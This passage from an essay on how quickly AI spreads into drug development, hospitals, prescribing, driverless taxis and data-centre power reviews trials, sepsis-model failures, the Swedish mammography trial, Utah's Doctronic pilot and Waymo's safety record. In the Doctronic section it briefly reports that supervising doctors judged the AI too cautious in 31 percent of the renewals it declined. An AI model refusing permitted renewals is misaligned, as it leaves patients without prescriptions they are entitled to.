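In a later interview with Patel, Amodei suggested that trials of AI-designed drugs might take one year. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Tests on rats are unusually good at predicting which osteoporosis drugs will work, and 84 percent of large trials succeed, compared with 58 percent across all diseases. Yet these trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough of them to break a bone. Each trial costs $500 million to $1 billion, and only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development.

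A drug that prevented almost every fracture would need a smaller trial, as Amodei says, but its makers would still have to wait for fractures in the comparison group. Teslo would prefer to measure something that changes sooner and reliably predicts the outcome, such as bone density. AI could help find such measures. But getting bone density accepted took a 12-year effort, mainly because companies held the trial data separately, few had a reason to pay for the work, and the FDA's procedure was long and opaque.

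Teslo also points out that AI needs data from people to design better drugs. Reed (2026) makes a broader version of this point in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubting that a data centre of geniuses cut off from the economy could cure Alzheimer's disease. This is a good objection to an isolated AI, but the AI Amodei describes would run experiments.

Amodei adds that people generally use new medicines once they exist. Vaccines are a partial exception, because they stop an epidemic only if enough people accept them. Stopping one typically requires 70 to 90 percent of the population to be immune, according to GAO's 2021 report. If a vaccine blocked infection in 94 percent of recipients and nobody had immunity from an earlier infection, 74 to 96 percent of people would have to take it. Refusal by about a quarter of the population could therefore keep the epidemic going, and approval after two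 months might have increased refusals. Hoge told Congress that careful quality checks can slow production but are essential to public confidence.

### AI-designed drugs and the FDA's rules

Drugs designed with AI go through the same kinds of trial as other drugs. In 2025 the company Insilico Medicine published results from a trial of rentosertib in 71 patients with a fatal lung disease. AI had helped choose both the drug's target in the body and the molecule itself. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out more air than before, while those on a placebo got slightly worse. This was encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

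In 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it said could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. Developing a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years, and OpenAI puts the average length of clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years. If a drug takes 12.5 years in all and AI makes everything except the trials ten times faster, the total falls to eight years, so patients get the drug only about 1.6 times as fast.

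Some companies are therefore working on the trials themselves. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials* (Perrigo, 2026) describes one of them, Formation Bio. Teslo expects that tools that match patients to trials or draft applications will help only a little unless the rules change. She recommends Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator only receives notice. People in the industry told her that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States.

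The FDA has begun to change the evidence it requires. In April 2025 it announced a plan to replace some animal tests of antibody drugs with other methods, including computer models. It has also issued guidance on using AI to support decisions about drugs. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi approve of this approach but want the agency to move much faster. They propose that the FDA tie each required test to a specific question and drop the test if a proven model can answer that question instead. For a near copy of an existing biological drug, laboratory comparisons may already make a new trial of its benefits unnecessary. They would still insist on a trial in people for a drug aimed at an Alzheimer's mechanism that has never been tested in humans.

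## Medicine: approved hospital systems and doctors who use chatbots on their own

AI gets into hospitals in two ways. Managers may buy a system, connect it to the patient records and train staff to use it, which can take years. A doctor may also unofficially open a chatbot on a phone and ask about the next patient. This takes a minute, but usually nobody records whether the advice was good.

### A sepsis predictor that missed most cases

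In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, sells a model that monitors those records and warns staff when a patient seems likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals have installed it.

The first version of the sepsis prediction model looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis. It gave alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved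 sepsis.

The essay blames errors such as training the model with an input that recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This input predicts sepsis well in old records, because patients on such antibiotics often do have it. But if a doctor suspects sepsis and orders the drugs at three o'clock, an alert from the model at four counts as a correct prediction and gives the doctor no new information. To be useful, the model must recognise sepsis before the doctor orders antibiotics, when it lacks one of its most useful inputs.

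Outside tests of the first version gave very different results. These tests often use AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs between 0.47 and 0.83 for the first version. In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which is trained on each hospital's own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 stays in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but still a great many false alerts.

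Even a good model can produce more false alerts than useful ones when most patients don't have the disease. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model catches 40 of them but also gives an alert for one in ten of the others. Nurses receive 40 useful alerts and 95 false ones, and may start to ignore them all.

A more capable AI could probably have spotted the antibiotics problem by reading the list of inputs. It could also do much of the work of adapting the model to each hospital. The hospital would still need to test the adapted model on its own patients. Hospitals commonly install such tools without doing this, so official approval did not guarantee a proper test.

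### The Swedish mammography trial

Researchers in southwest Sweden tested AI far more thoroughly. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly split about 106,000 women who came for breast screening into two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

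Interim results in 2023 showed that AI had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The researchers also found more cancers with AI, but that alone does not prove a benefit. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding more of those only leads to unnecessary treatment. So the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. If AI helps find dangerous cancers earlier, fewer of them should appear between screenings.

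The researchers had to follow everyone for two years to count these cancers, because a woman with a clear result in December 2022 might find a lump in November 2024. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, almost five years after the trial began.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
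| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |

The share in the last row is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers, or 338 ÷ 420 with AI. False alarms were no more common with AI. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common, but that difference could be due to chance, since the two groups had only 175 in total. The trial is convincing evidence that AI can save work without making screening worse, but weaker evidence that it prevents dangerous cancers from being missed.

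With more clinics, the researchers could have recruited the women sooner, and AI might have shortened the year or so of analysis after the follow-up. But the two-year follow-up itself depends on how fast tumours grow. A long trial is also a problem when software changes quickly, because a clinic reading the results in 2026 has to decide whether they apply to the version now on sale.

### Chatbots without a hospital's permission

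Doctors did not wait for trials like this before using chatbots. The American Medical Association found that 66 percent of doctors it surveyed used some kind of AI at work in 2024, up from 38 percent a year earlier. That figure includes approved tools, such as programs that write up notes. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The group called this figure obsolete because it expected use to keep growing. One of its members, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, describes colleagues typing in a treatment plan and asking whether the AI sees any red flags.

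Patients use chatbots on a much larger scale. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, often when clinics were closed. Like the business surveys, these figures measure how many people use AI but give very little evidence of how much it changes their treatment.

Experiments suggest that people do not automatically benefit from a chatbot's knowledge when they use it. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those with only their usual resources scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone did considerably better than either group, so the doctors who could use it often did not take the better answer available to them.

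Members of the public had more trouble. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong with an imaginary patient. When the researchers gave the chatbots the full description, they identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in less than 35 percent, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Chatbot users often left out important symptoms or overlooked the right suggestion among several. These experiments used models from 2024. Today's models are much more capable and may ask about missing symptoms, so the gap has probably narrowed.

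*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. Such cases prove that harm happens but not how often, and medical journals also rarely report on people whose chatbot sent them to a doctor in time. The Swedish researchers could count the cancers that AI missed because they had a list of every woman in the trial, but nobody has a list of the people who asked a chatbot about chest pain and stayed at home.

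### Do cautious or aggressive users set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor use the sepsis predictor to argue that AI spreads slowly where errors are costly. They also looked at about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about people in areas including crime, insurance and child protection. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots.

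The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. To use a sepsis predictor, a hospital needs a director who holds meetings, pays for the product and hires people to connect it, but a doctor can skip all of that and ask a chatbot a question much as they would ask a colleague. On this view, the old prediction tools never had to spread, because doctors went straight to something better without asking the hospital.

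Doctors and patients who use chatbots on their own are bypassing the institution, and anyone who counted only hospital contracts would miss it. Doctors can get a second opinion at three in the morning, and patients can arrive with a list of questions or a possible diagnosis. But they still need the institution for almost everything that comes after the advice. If a chatbot correctly suspects pneumonia, the patient needs someone to take an X-ray and prescribe antibiotics. A chatbot can't operate or bill an insurer for an examination, and it has no medical licence that could be revoked if its advice is wrong.

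Doctors' unofficial use of chatbots also cannot replace the sepsis predictor, even though the predictor's first version was bad. Doctors ask chatbots about patients who already seem worrying. The predictor is meant to monitor the other patients, which requires continuous access to records that only the hospital can grant.

So the aggressive users do determine how quickly doctors adopt AI for advice. They can move fast partly because a doctor remains responsible for the decision, which makes an occasional bad answer tolerable. Their speed is much weaker evidence about how soon hospitals will let AI act without a doctor, the kind of use that most concerns Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project's forecast does not depend on hospitals moving fast, however, because it rests mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. The project expects some other organisations to resist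 for as long as they can.

### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

In the United States, state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah has an office that can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI, and in January 2026 it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce calls this the first state-approved programme in which an AI legally takes part in decisions about renewing prescriptions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

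A patient pays $4, proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The system checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in the patient's health. If everything seems in order, it can send a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The system covers about 190 common medicines, excludes controlled drugs, and cannot start a new treatment or change a dose.

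The contract, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), requires three phases of supervision:

- Doctors check each of the first 250 patients' renewals before it goes to the pharmacy.
- They check the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards.
- From then on, they check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

In practice, the first phase became longer. Deseret News (2026) reports that the threshold is now 250 renewals in each of nine classes of medicine, or at least 2,250 in total.

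Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the doctor checking its work agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97 percent of the renewals. Doctronic advertises the 97 percent figure, but this method favors the AI because a second doctor could approve renewals the first had questioned, while nobody rechecked the ones the first had approved. The doctors also worked for Doctronic. They thought the AI was too cautious in 31 percent of the cases where it declined to renew.

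Later figures are less impressive. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises state data, obtained by journalists, showing that the system received 2,317 requests from January to September but completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the results for the state. If only completed renewals count towards the 2,250, the first phase would take almost three years at this pace, but the contract can run for two years at most.

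A more capable AI might complete more of the requests, but it might need information it doesn't have. Some of the medicines are safe only with regular blood tests. The system asks patients whether they have had these tests, but researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no evidence in the public documents that it can see the results. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to patients' health records a condition of the pilot. Giving the AI those records would mean connecting it to the clinics that hold them, integration work the pilot had largely avoided.

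Utah's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news. In April it recommended suspending the programme immediately, arguing that patients who renew prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, citing the doctors' checks, but later set up a joint working group with the board. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) quotes a critic who wanted the state to redesign the pilot and warned that moving too fast could damage public trust.

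Doctronic bypassed the licensing board with help from another part of the same government. The legal obstacle, which had looked like one of the hardest, disappeared within months because the state had already given an office the power to remove it. Collecting enough cases to show that the system is safe has been slower.

Utah has nevertheless widened the experiment. It approved another company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric prescriptions. In October it authorised an AI to issue first-time acne prescriptions, though KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) notes that doctors must review every case. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by then four pilots were under way and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licensing AI medical services permanently.

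### Who answers for a mistake?

If a doctor renews the wrong medicine, the patient knows whom to blame. The doctor usually has an insurer, and a board can take away the doctor's licence. If Doctronic's system makes the same mistake in Utah, responsibility could fall on the company, a doctor who checked earlier renewals, the pharmacy or the state.

The contract leaves patients free to seek any legal remedy. But Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic's terms of service limit damages and require individual arbitration instead of court. The state has also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, which may pay for an injury. The state can end the contract at any time, which is the closest equivalent to revoking a licence.

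Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, says courts have not worked out who is liable for injuries caused by AI, mostly because nobody has brought them a case. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she considers most of the medicines low-risk but warns that permission for one use of AI can quickly turn into permission for many. Better AI would cause fewer injuries, but somebody would still have to pay for the rest. A legislature could settle who pays in one session by making the company liable, as long as insurers were willing to cover it.

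### The FDA and the radiologists

The states license doctors and the FDA regulates medical devices, so it is unclear which should oversee an AI that prescribes. Doctronic's executives say their system practises medicine and so comes under state authority. Some experts think it also falls under the FDA's authority, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

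The FDA can let medical AI onto the market quickly. It has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. Most makers only had to show that their product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which often requires no new trial on patients. A 2016 law also exempts some software that advises doctors, provided they can check the reasons for its advice. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

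In 2018 the agency even authorised an AI system to make a diagnosis alone. The system, then called IDx-DR, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a specialist reviewing them. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients and accepted liability for the system's errors. The task was narrow, and patients with a positive result went on to see an eye doctor.

Mousa (2025) reports in *The algorithm will see you now* that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

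Mousa gives several reasons. Most of the products detect one kind of problem in one kind of image, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover a radiologist's ordinary work. Many do worse on images from hospitals that did not supply their training data. Regulators and insurers are much more willing to accept software that helps a radiologist than software that works alone. More general models may solve the first two problems, but they would not by themselves change insurers' policies.

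Radiologists also do more than read images. In one study that Mousa cites, they spent 36 percent of their time on reading and the rest on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues, supervising scans and teaching. If AI cut all their reading by 44 percent, as it did for mammograms in Sweden, it would free about 16 percent of their working time. Hospitals with a backlog of scans could easily use that time to read more of them.

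## Driverless taxis: learning, permits and public consent

A driverless taxi does a safety-critical job by itself on public streets, whereas most medical AI helps a doctor who remains responsible for the decision. Google began its driverless car project in 2009, and the project became Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet. By 4 November 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and provided more than 500,000 trips a week, according to Sacra.

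### From test drivers to half a million rides a week

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts the project, with test drivers at the wheel |
| 2015 | A blind man rides alone through Austin, Texas, in a prototype |
| 2017 | Waymo tests cars near Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in some Phoenix suburbs |
| August 2023 | California allows paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco, day and night |
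| March 2025 | Rides begin in Austin through Uber's app |
| November 2025 | Waymo starts taking passengers on freeways |
| September 2026 | Denver, San Diego and Tampa open |

In early 2023, Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles without a human driver, 14 years after the project began. By June 2026 its fleet was driving that far about every two days.

Waymo's weekly rides grew quickly at first, from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The article suggested that they would likely reach a million by early 2026 if growth continued at that rate. But they had reached about 450,000 by December 2025, and had risen just over 10% more by November 2026.

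Waymo was entering new cities much faster than it was adding rides. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company served six metropolitan areas in February and 15 cities by the end of October. The new services start small. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg figures showing that in September Waymo had more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco but only dozens each in Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

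### Where the time went

Until 2020, the main obstacle to driverless taxis was that the cars could not drive well enough. Arizona required very little of companies that wanted to test there, so if Waymo had had a reliable driverless car in 2016, it could have started carrying passengers in Phoenix soon afterwards.

The six years since then are harder to divide between delay caused by regulation and delay caused by Waymo's own pace. Scott Alexander's estimate that regulation delayed Waymo by about five years looks high, because the company was also slow to expand where it needed little permission. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, yet Waymo did not open in Austin until 2025 or in Dallas until 2026.

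Waymo's services in Dallas and San Diego were delayed for different reasons. In Dallas, Waymo began driverless rides for people on a waiting list in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in August (Waymo's *From the road*, 2026). It had still not begun driverless tests on the city's freeways. No regulator required the six-month wait. In San Diego, the first of two state agencies approved the service in November 2025 and the second in mid-August 2026. The first passengers rode about two weeks later, and Waymo opened the service to everyone on 14 October. The permit process probably caused most of the delay in San Diego, although Waymo may have used some of that time to prepare.

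A robotaxi company has to repeat its early steps when it enters a new country. Waymo announced plans in August 2026 to launch in Germany, but it first had to map a city's streets and test its cars with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

Vehicles and money also limit Waymo's growth. The company plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). It reportedly wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would have meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It has begun to replace its modified Jaguars with a cheaper van, the Ojai, but had only about 300 of these in service in August (ChinaTechNews, *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities*, 2026). Waymo raised $16 billion from investors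 in February and another $5 billion from lenders in October. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

Adding cars does not always increase rides. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3 percent fewer rides. Its cars had no passenger for 48 percent of those miles. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, or Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas. Waymo had also stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Rides recovered to a record 357,000 a week in September.

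The engineering is therefore unfinished, and Waymo's staff still help cars that get stuck or meet something unusual. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California that quarter, or about four for every 100 rides. The rate per mile did not fall between the two quarters, so a larger fleet would need more helpers unless the software improves.

### The safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco and Atlanta areas. It compares its crashes with those of people driving ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. The counts below are approximations calculated from its published percentages.

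| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95 percent |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 percent |
| Someone reports any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 percent |

These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault. The biggest reduction is at intersections, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes than expected. The reduction is smaller for front-to-rear collisions, at 48 percent, and these make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

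People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32 percent that go unreported. That adjustment might be wrong for a particular city, but it could not account for an 82 percent difference. Waymo does not adjust the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Waymo's injury crashes may also have fallen partly because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. In California, about 41 percent of Waymo's miles in the second quarter were driven without a passenger. But an airbag can open in an empty car too, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

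The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found that its cars still had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent models. A comparison with sober, professional taxi drivers would be useful, but Waymo says there are no public figures for them.

The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads Waymo has already mapped. It also reports that critics want more independent studies because Waymo produced or co-wrote much of the research. Waymo publishes the data behind its figures, and federal rules require it to report its crashes. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom Waymo quotes, considers the similar results in different cities a reason to trust them.

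Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show how they affect deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average drivers would have had roughly three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. If Waymo were twice as safe, it would typically have had one or two, but average drivers would also have about a one in six chance of having at most one. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo.

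Showing that a car has half the usual death rate would take about 1.25 billion miles, a distance over which average drivers would have about 15 deaths. At the 4 million miles a week it was driving in June, Waymo would need nearly five more years, though a growing fleet would get there sooner. In the meantime, Waymo offers simulations as evidence. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

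### Who can say no

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. A driverless car is both, so a company may need permission from several authorities.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle standards. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply, and Waymo's cars still have steering wheels and pedals, so the company has not needed special federal approval to put them on the road. A carmaker that wants to omit these controls usually needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. A bill before the House of Representatives in February 2026 proposed raising this limit to 90,000 and preventing states from setting their own performance standards for automated driving.

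NHTSA can also act after something goes wrong. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off.

States decide whether a car needs a human driver, and their rules differ greatly. California requires permits from its motor vehicle department and, for paid rides, from its Public Utilities Commission. New York's law is written for cars in which a person has a hand on the wheel. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxis outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan the next month because the legislature did not support it. Taxi drivers and their allies had opposed the plan.

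Cities often have less power over driverless taxis than their residents expect. San Francisco's fire chief complained in 2023 that driverless cars had obstructed her crews 55 times that year, and city officials asked the state to hold back the taxis' expansion. The state's Public Utilities Commission approved it anyway, by three votes to one. But a city that owns an airport can keep the taxis away from it, and city politicians can make expansion harder elsewhere. In 2025, Boston councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless car.

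Waymo's list of cities in September 2026 included none in the Northeast or the Midwest, partly because of politics and partly because of those regions' snowy winters. Waymo will gain more experience of snow in Denver, where service opened that month, but that won't change the law in New York.

Waymo's safety record has not settled these disputes, partly because they are about more than safety. A taxi driver who expects to lose work has a reason to oppose the cars even if they never crash. Better safety evidence might win over a legislator who worries about pedestrians, but one who wants to protect drivers' jobs would need something else, such as compensation for drivers or a slower introduction.

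### Uber and Cruise

Uber tried to go around the regulators. In December 2016 it began giving rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it did not need one because a person sat at the wheel. California cancelled the cars' registrations within a week, and Uber moved them to Arizona. In March 2018 one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, and Arizona suspended the tests.

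Uber's popularity had protected its ordinary taxi service, but it could not protect 16 experimental cars that few customers would miss. The cars were easy to find, and the state could cancel their registrations.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its permits after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

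California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 75 days after the Public Utilities Commission had approved its expansion. The department called the cars unsafe and said Cruise had withheld information, because the company had not made clear at first that the taxi had dragged the woman. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later.

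Cruise corrected the software within about five weeks of the accident but never carried the public in driverless cars again. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

Waymo kept its permits throughout, so California punished one company without banning the technology. That probably helped Waymo as well as the public, since a state that can withdraw permission quickly risks less by granting it.

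### A comparison with China

Chinese companies need permits too, but they deal mainly with city governments, many of which want to attract the industry. In August 2022 Baidu received permission to run paid taxis with no staff inside in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. At the end of October 2025 it reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, a level that Waymo had reached about six months earlier.

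Government support has not given China an obvious lead, which suggests that the cost and quality of the cars matter at least as much as permits. The comparison is rough because taxi fares are much lower in China, which leaves less money to cover the cost of a car full of sensors. Official support also did not prevent local opposition. In 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan complained publicly that Baidu's cars were taking its drivers' work.

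### Can a machine learn to drive in twenty hours?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that driverless cars took two decades to develop because of safety concerns. They describe a loop in which better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions, where it collects better data for improving the software. Each round can be only somewhat more ambitious than the last.

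The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive within months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours of practice. It is evidently possible to learn much faster than Google's cars did. The group thinks the difference is probably data efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets out of each hour of experience. It sees no reason to assume that future AI will be less efficient than people, or that human efficiency is the limit.

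The mileage figures support this reply, at least on learning. Waymo's cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with test drivers, before the company opened its driverless service in 2020. A teenager who drives for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles. Waymo's software had over 30,000 times as much practice on the road, and many more miles in simulation.

Teenagers already know a lot about roads when they start learning to drive. By the age of 16, most have spent thousands of hours in cars and on pavements, and they know that a child may follow a ball into the road. An AI might get such knowledge from video and text, which would let it learn from a few hours of driving, as a teenager does. The AI Futures Project's argument depends on something like this working, but it does not require the AI to learn everything by driving.

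The harder problem for the comparison is that a passable teenage driver is not very safe. Americans aged 16 to 19 have about three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Society accepts this because young people need to get about and can gain experience only by driving.

A regulator has good reason to ask more of a driverless taxi fleet than of a new teenage driver, because thousands of taxis share the same software and can make the same mistake at once. When a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in streets across the city and the company had to suspend its service.

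### What a fast learner would still have to wait for

Suppose an AI could learn to drive very well in 20 hours. Its developer would know that it had passed every test so far, but would not yet know how often it caused serious crashes. The distance needed to find out depends on how rare such crashes are. If a car has none at all, a rough rule is

*n = 3 / r*

where *r* is the human crash rate per mile and *n* is the distance after which there is only a 5 percent chance that an average human driver would have done as well.

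Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles. The new AI would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash for us to be reasonably confident that its rate is lower. Waymo's cars each drive roughly 1,000 miles a week. At that rate, 100 cars would take nearly three years, 1,000 cars about 14 weeks, and 4,000 cars less than a month.

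So the wait depends less on how fast the AI learns than on how many cars people will allow on the road before they are shown to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that safety causes delay, but only because it limits testing. A developer could start with 100 cars, add more as they drove more miles without serious injuries, and finish testing within a year or two rather than two decades. Simulations could shorten the testing further if regulators trusted them.

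Greater data efficiency would have eliminated most of the 11 years before 2020 and some of the time since. An AI that learned from as little data as a person does would need fewer special tests for each new city and might do without detailed maps. It would probably cope sooner with freeways and snow, and need less remote help. Laws might have come earlier too, since states had little reason to write rules for driverless cars before the cars worked well.

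Advanced AI would still have to wait for permits from California's two agencies and for New York to change its law. It would also need vehicles and places to charge, clean and repair them. Waymo's cars each give about 125 rides a week on average. At that rate, the 20,000 cars planned for the end of 2027 would supply only 2.5 million rides a week, in a country where people make hundreds of millions of trips a day.

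## Power for data centres: private turbines and a second route to reactor approval

Many AI companies are building their own power stations because their data centres need a great deal of electricity. These companies have plenty of money, a strong reason to hurry and the best AI models, so if any organisation could use AI to escape the limits of physical capital, they should be among the first.

### Why they don't wait for the grid

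A company that wants to connect a large data centre to the grid has to ask the local utility, which studies whether its lines and power stations can handle the extra load. If they can't, the utility must build a substation, a transmission line or a new power station. That can take years, whereas an AI company can fill a building with chips in months.

The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, lists delays in grid connections among the main limits on the growth of data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned projects in Texas, northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and developers will not build all of them.

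Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, cites an estimate from the research firm Cleanview that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt of power. At that rate, a 500-megawatt data centre that waits two years for a connection gives up at least $10 billion in revenue, so its owner can afford to pay far more than the usual price to get electricity sooner.

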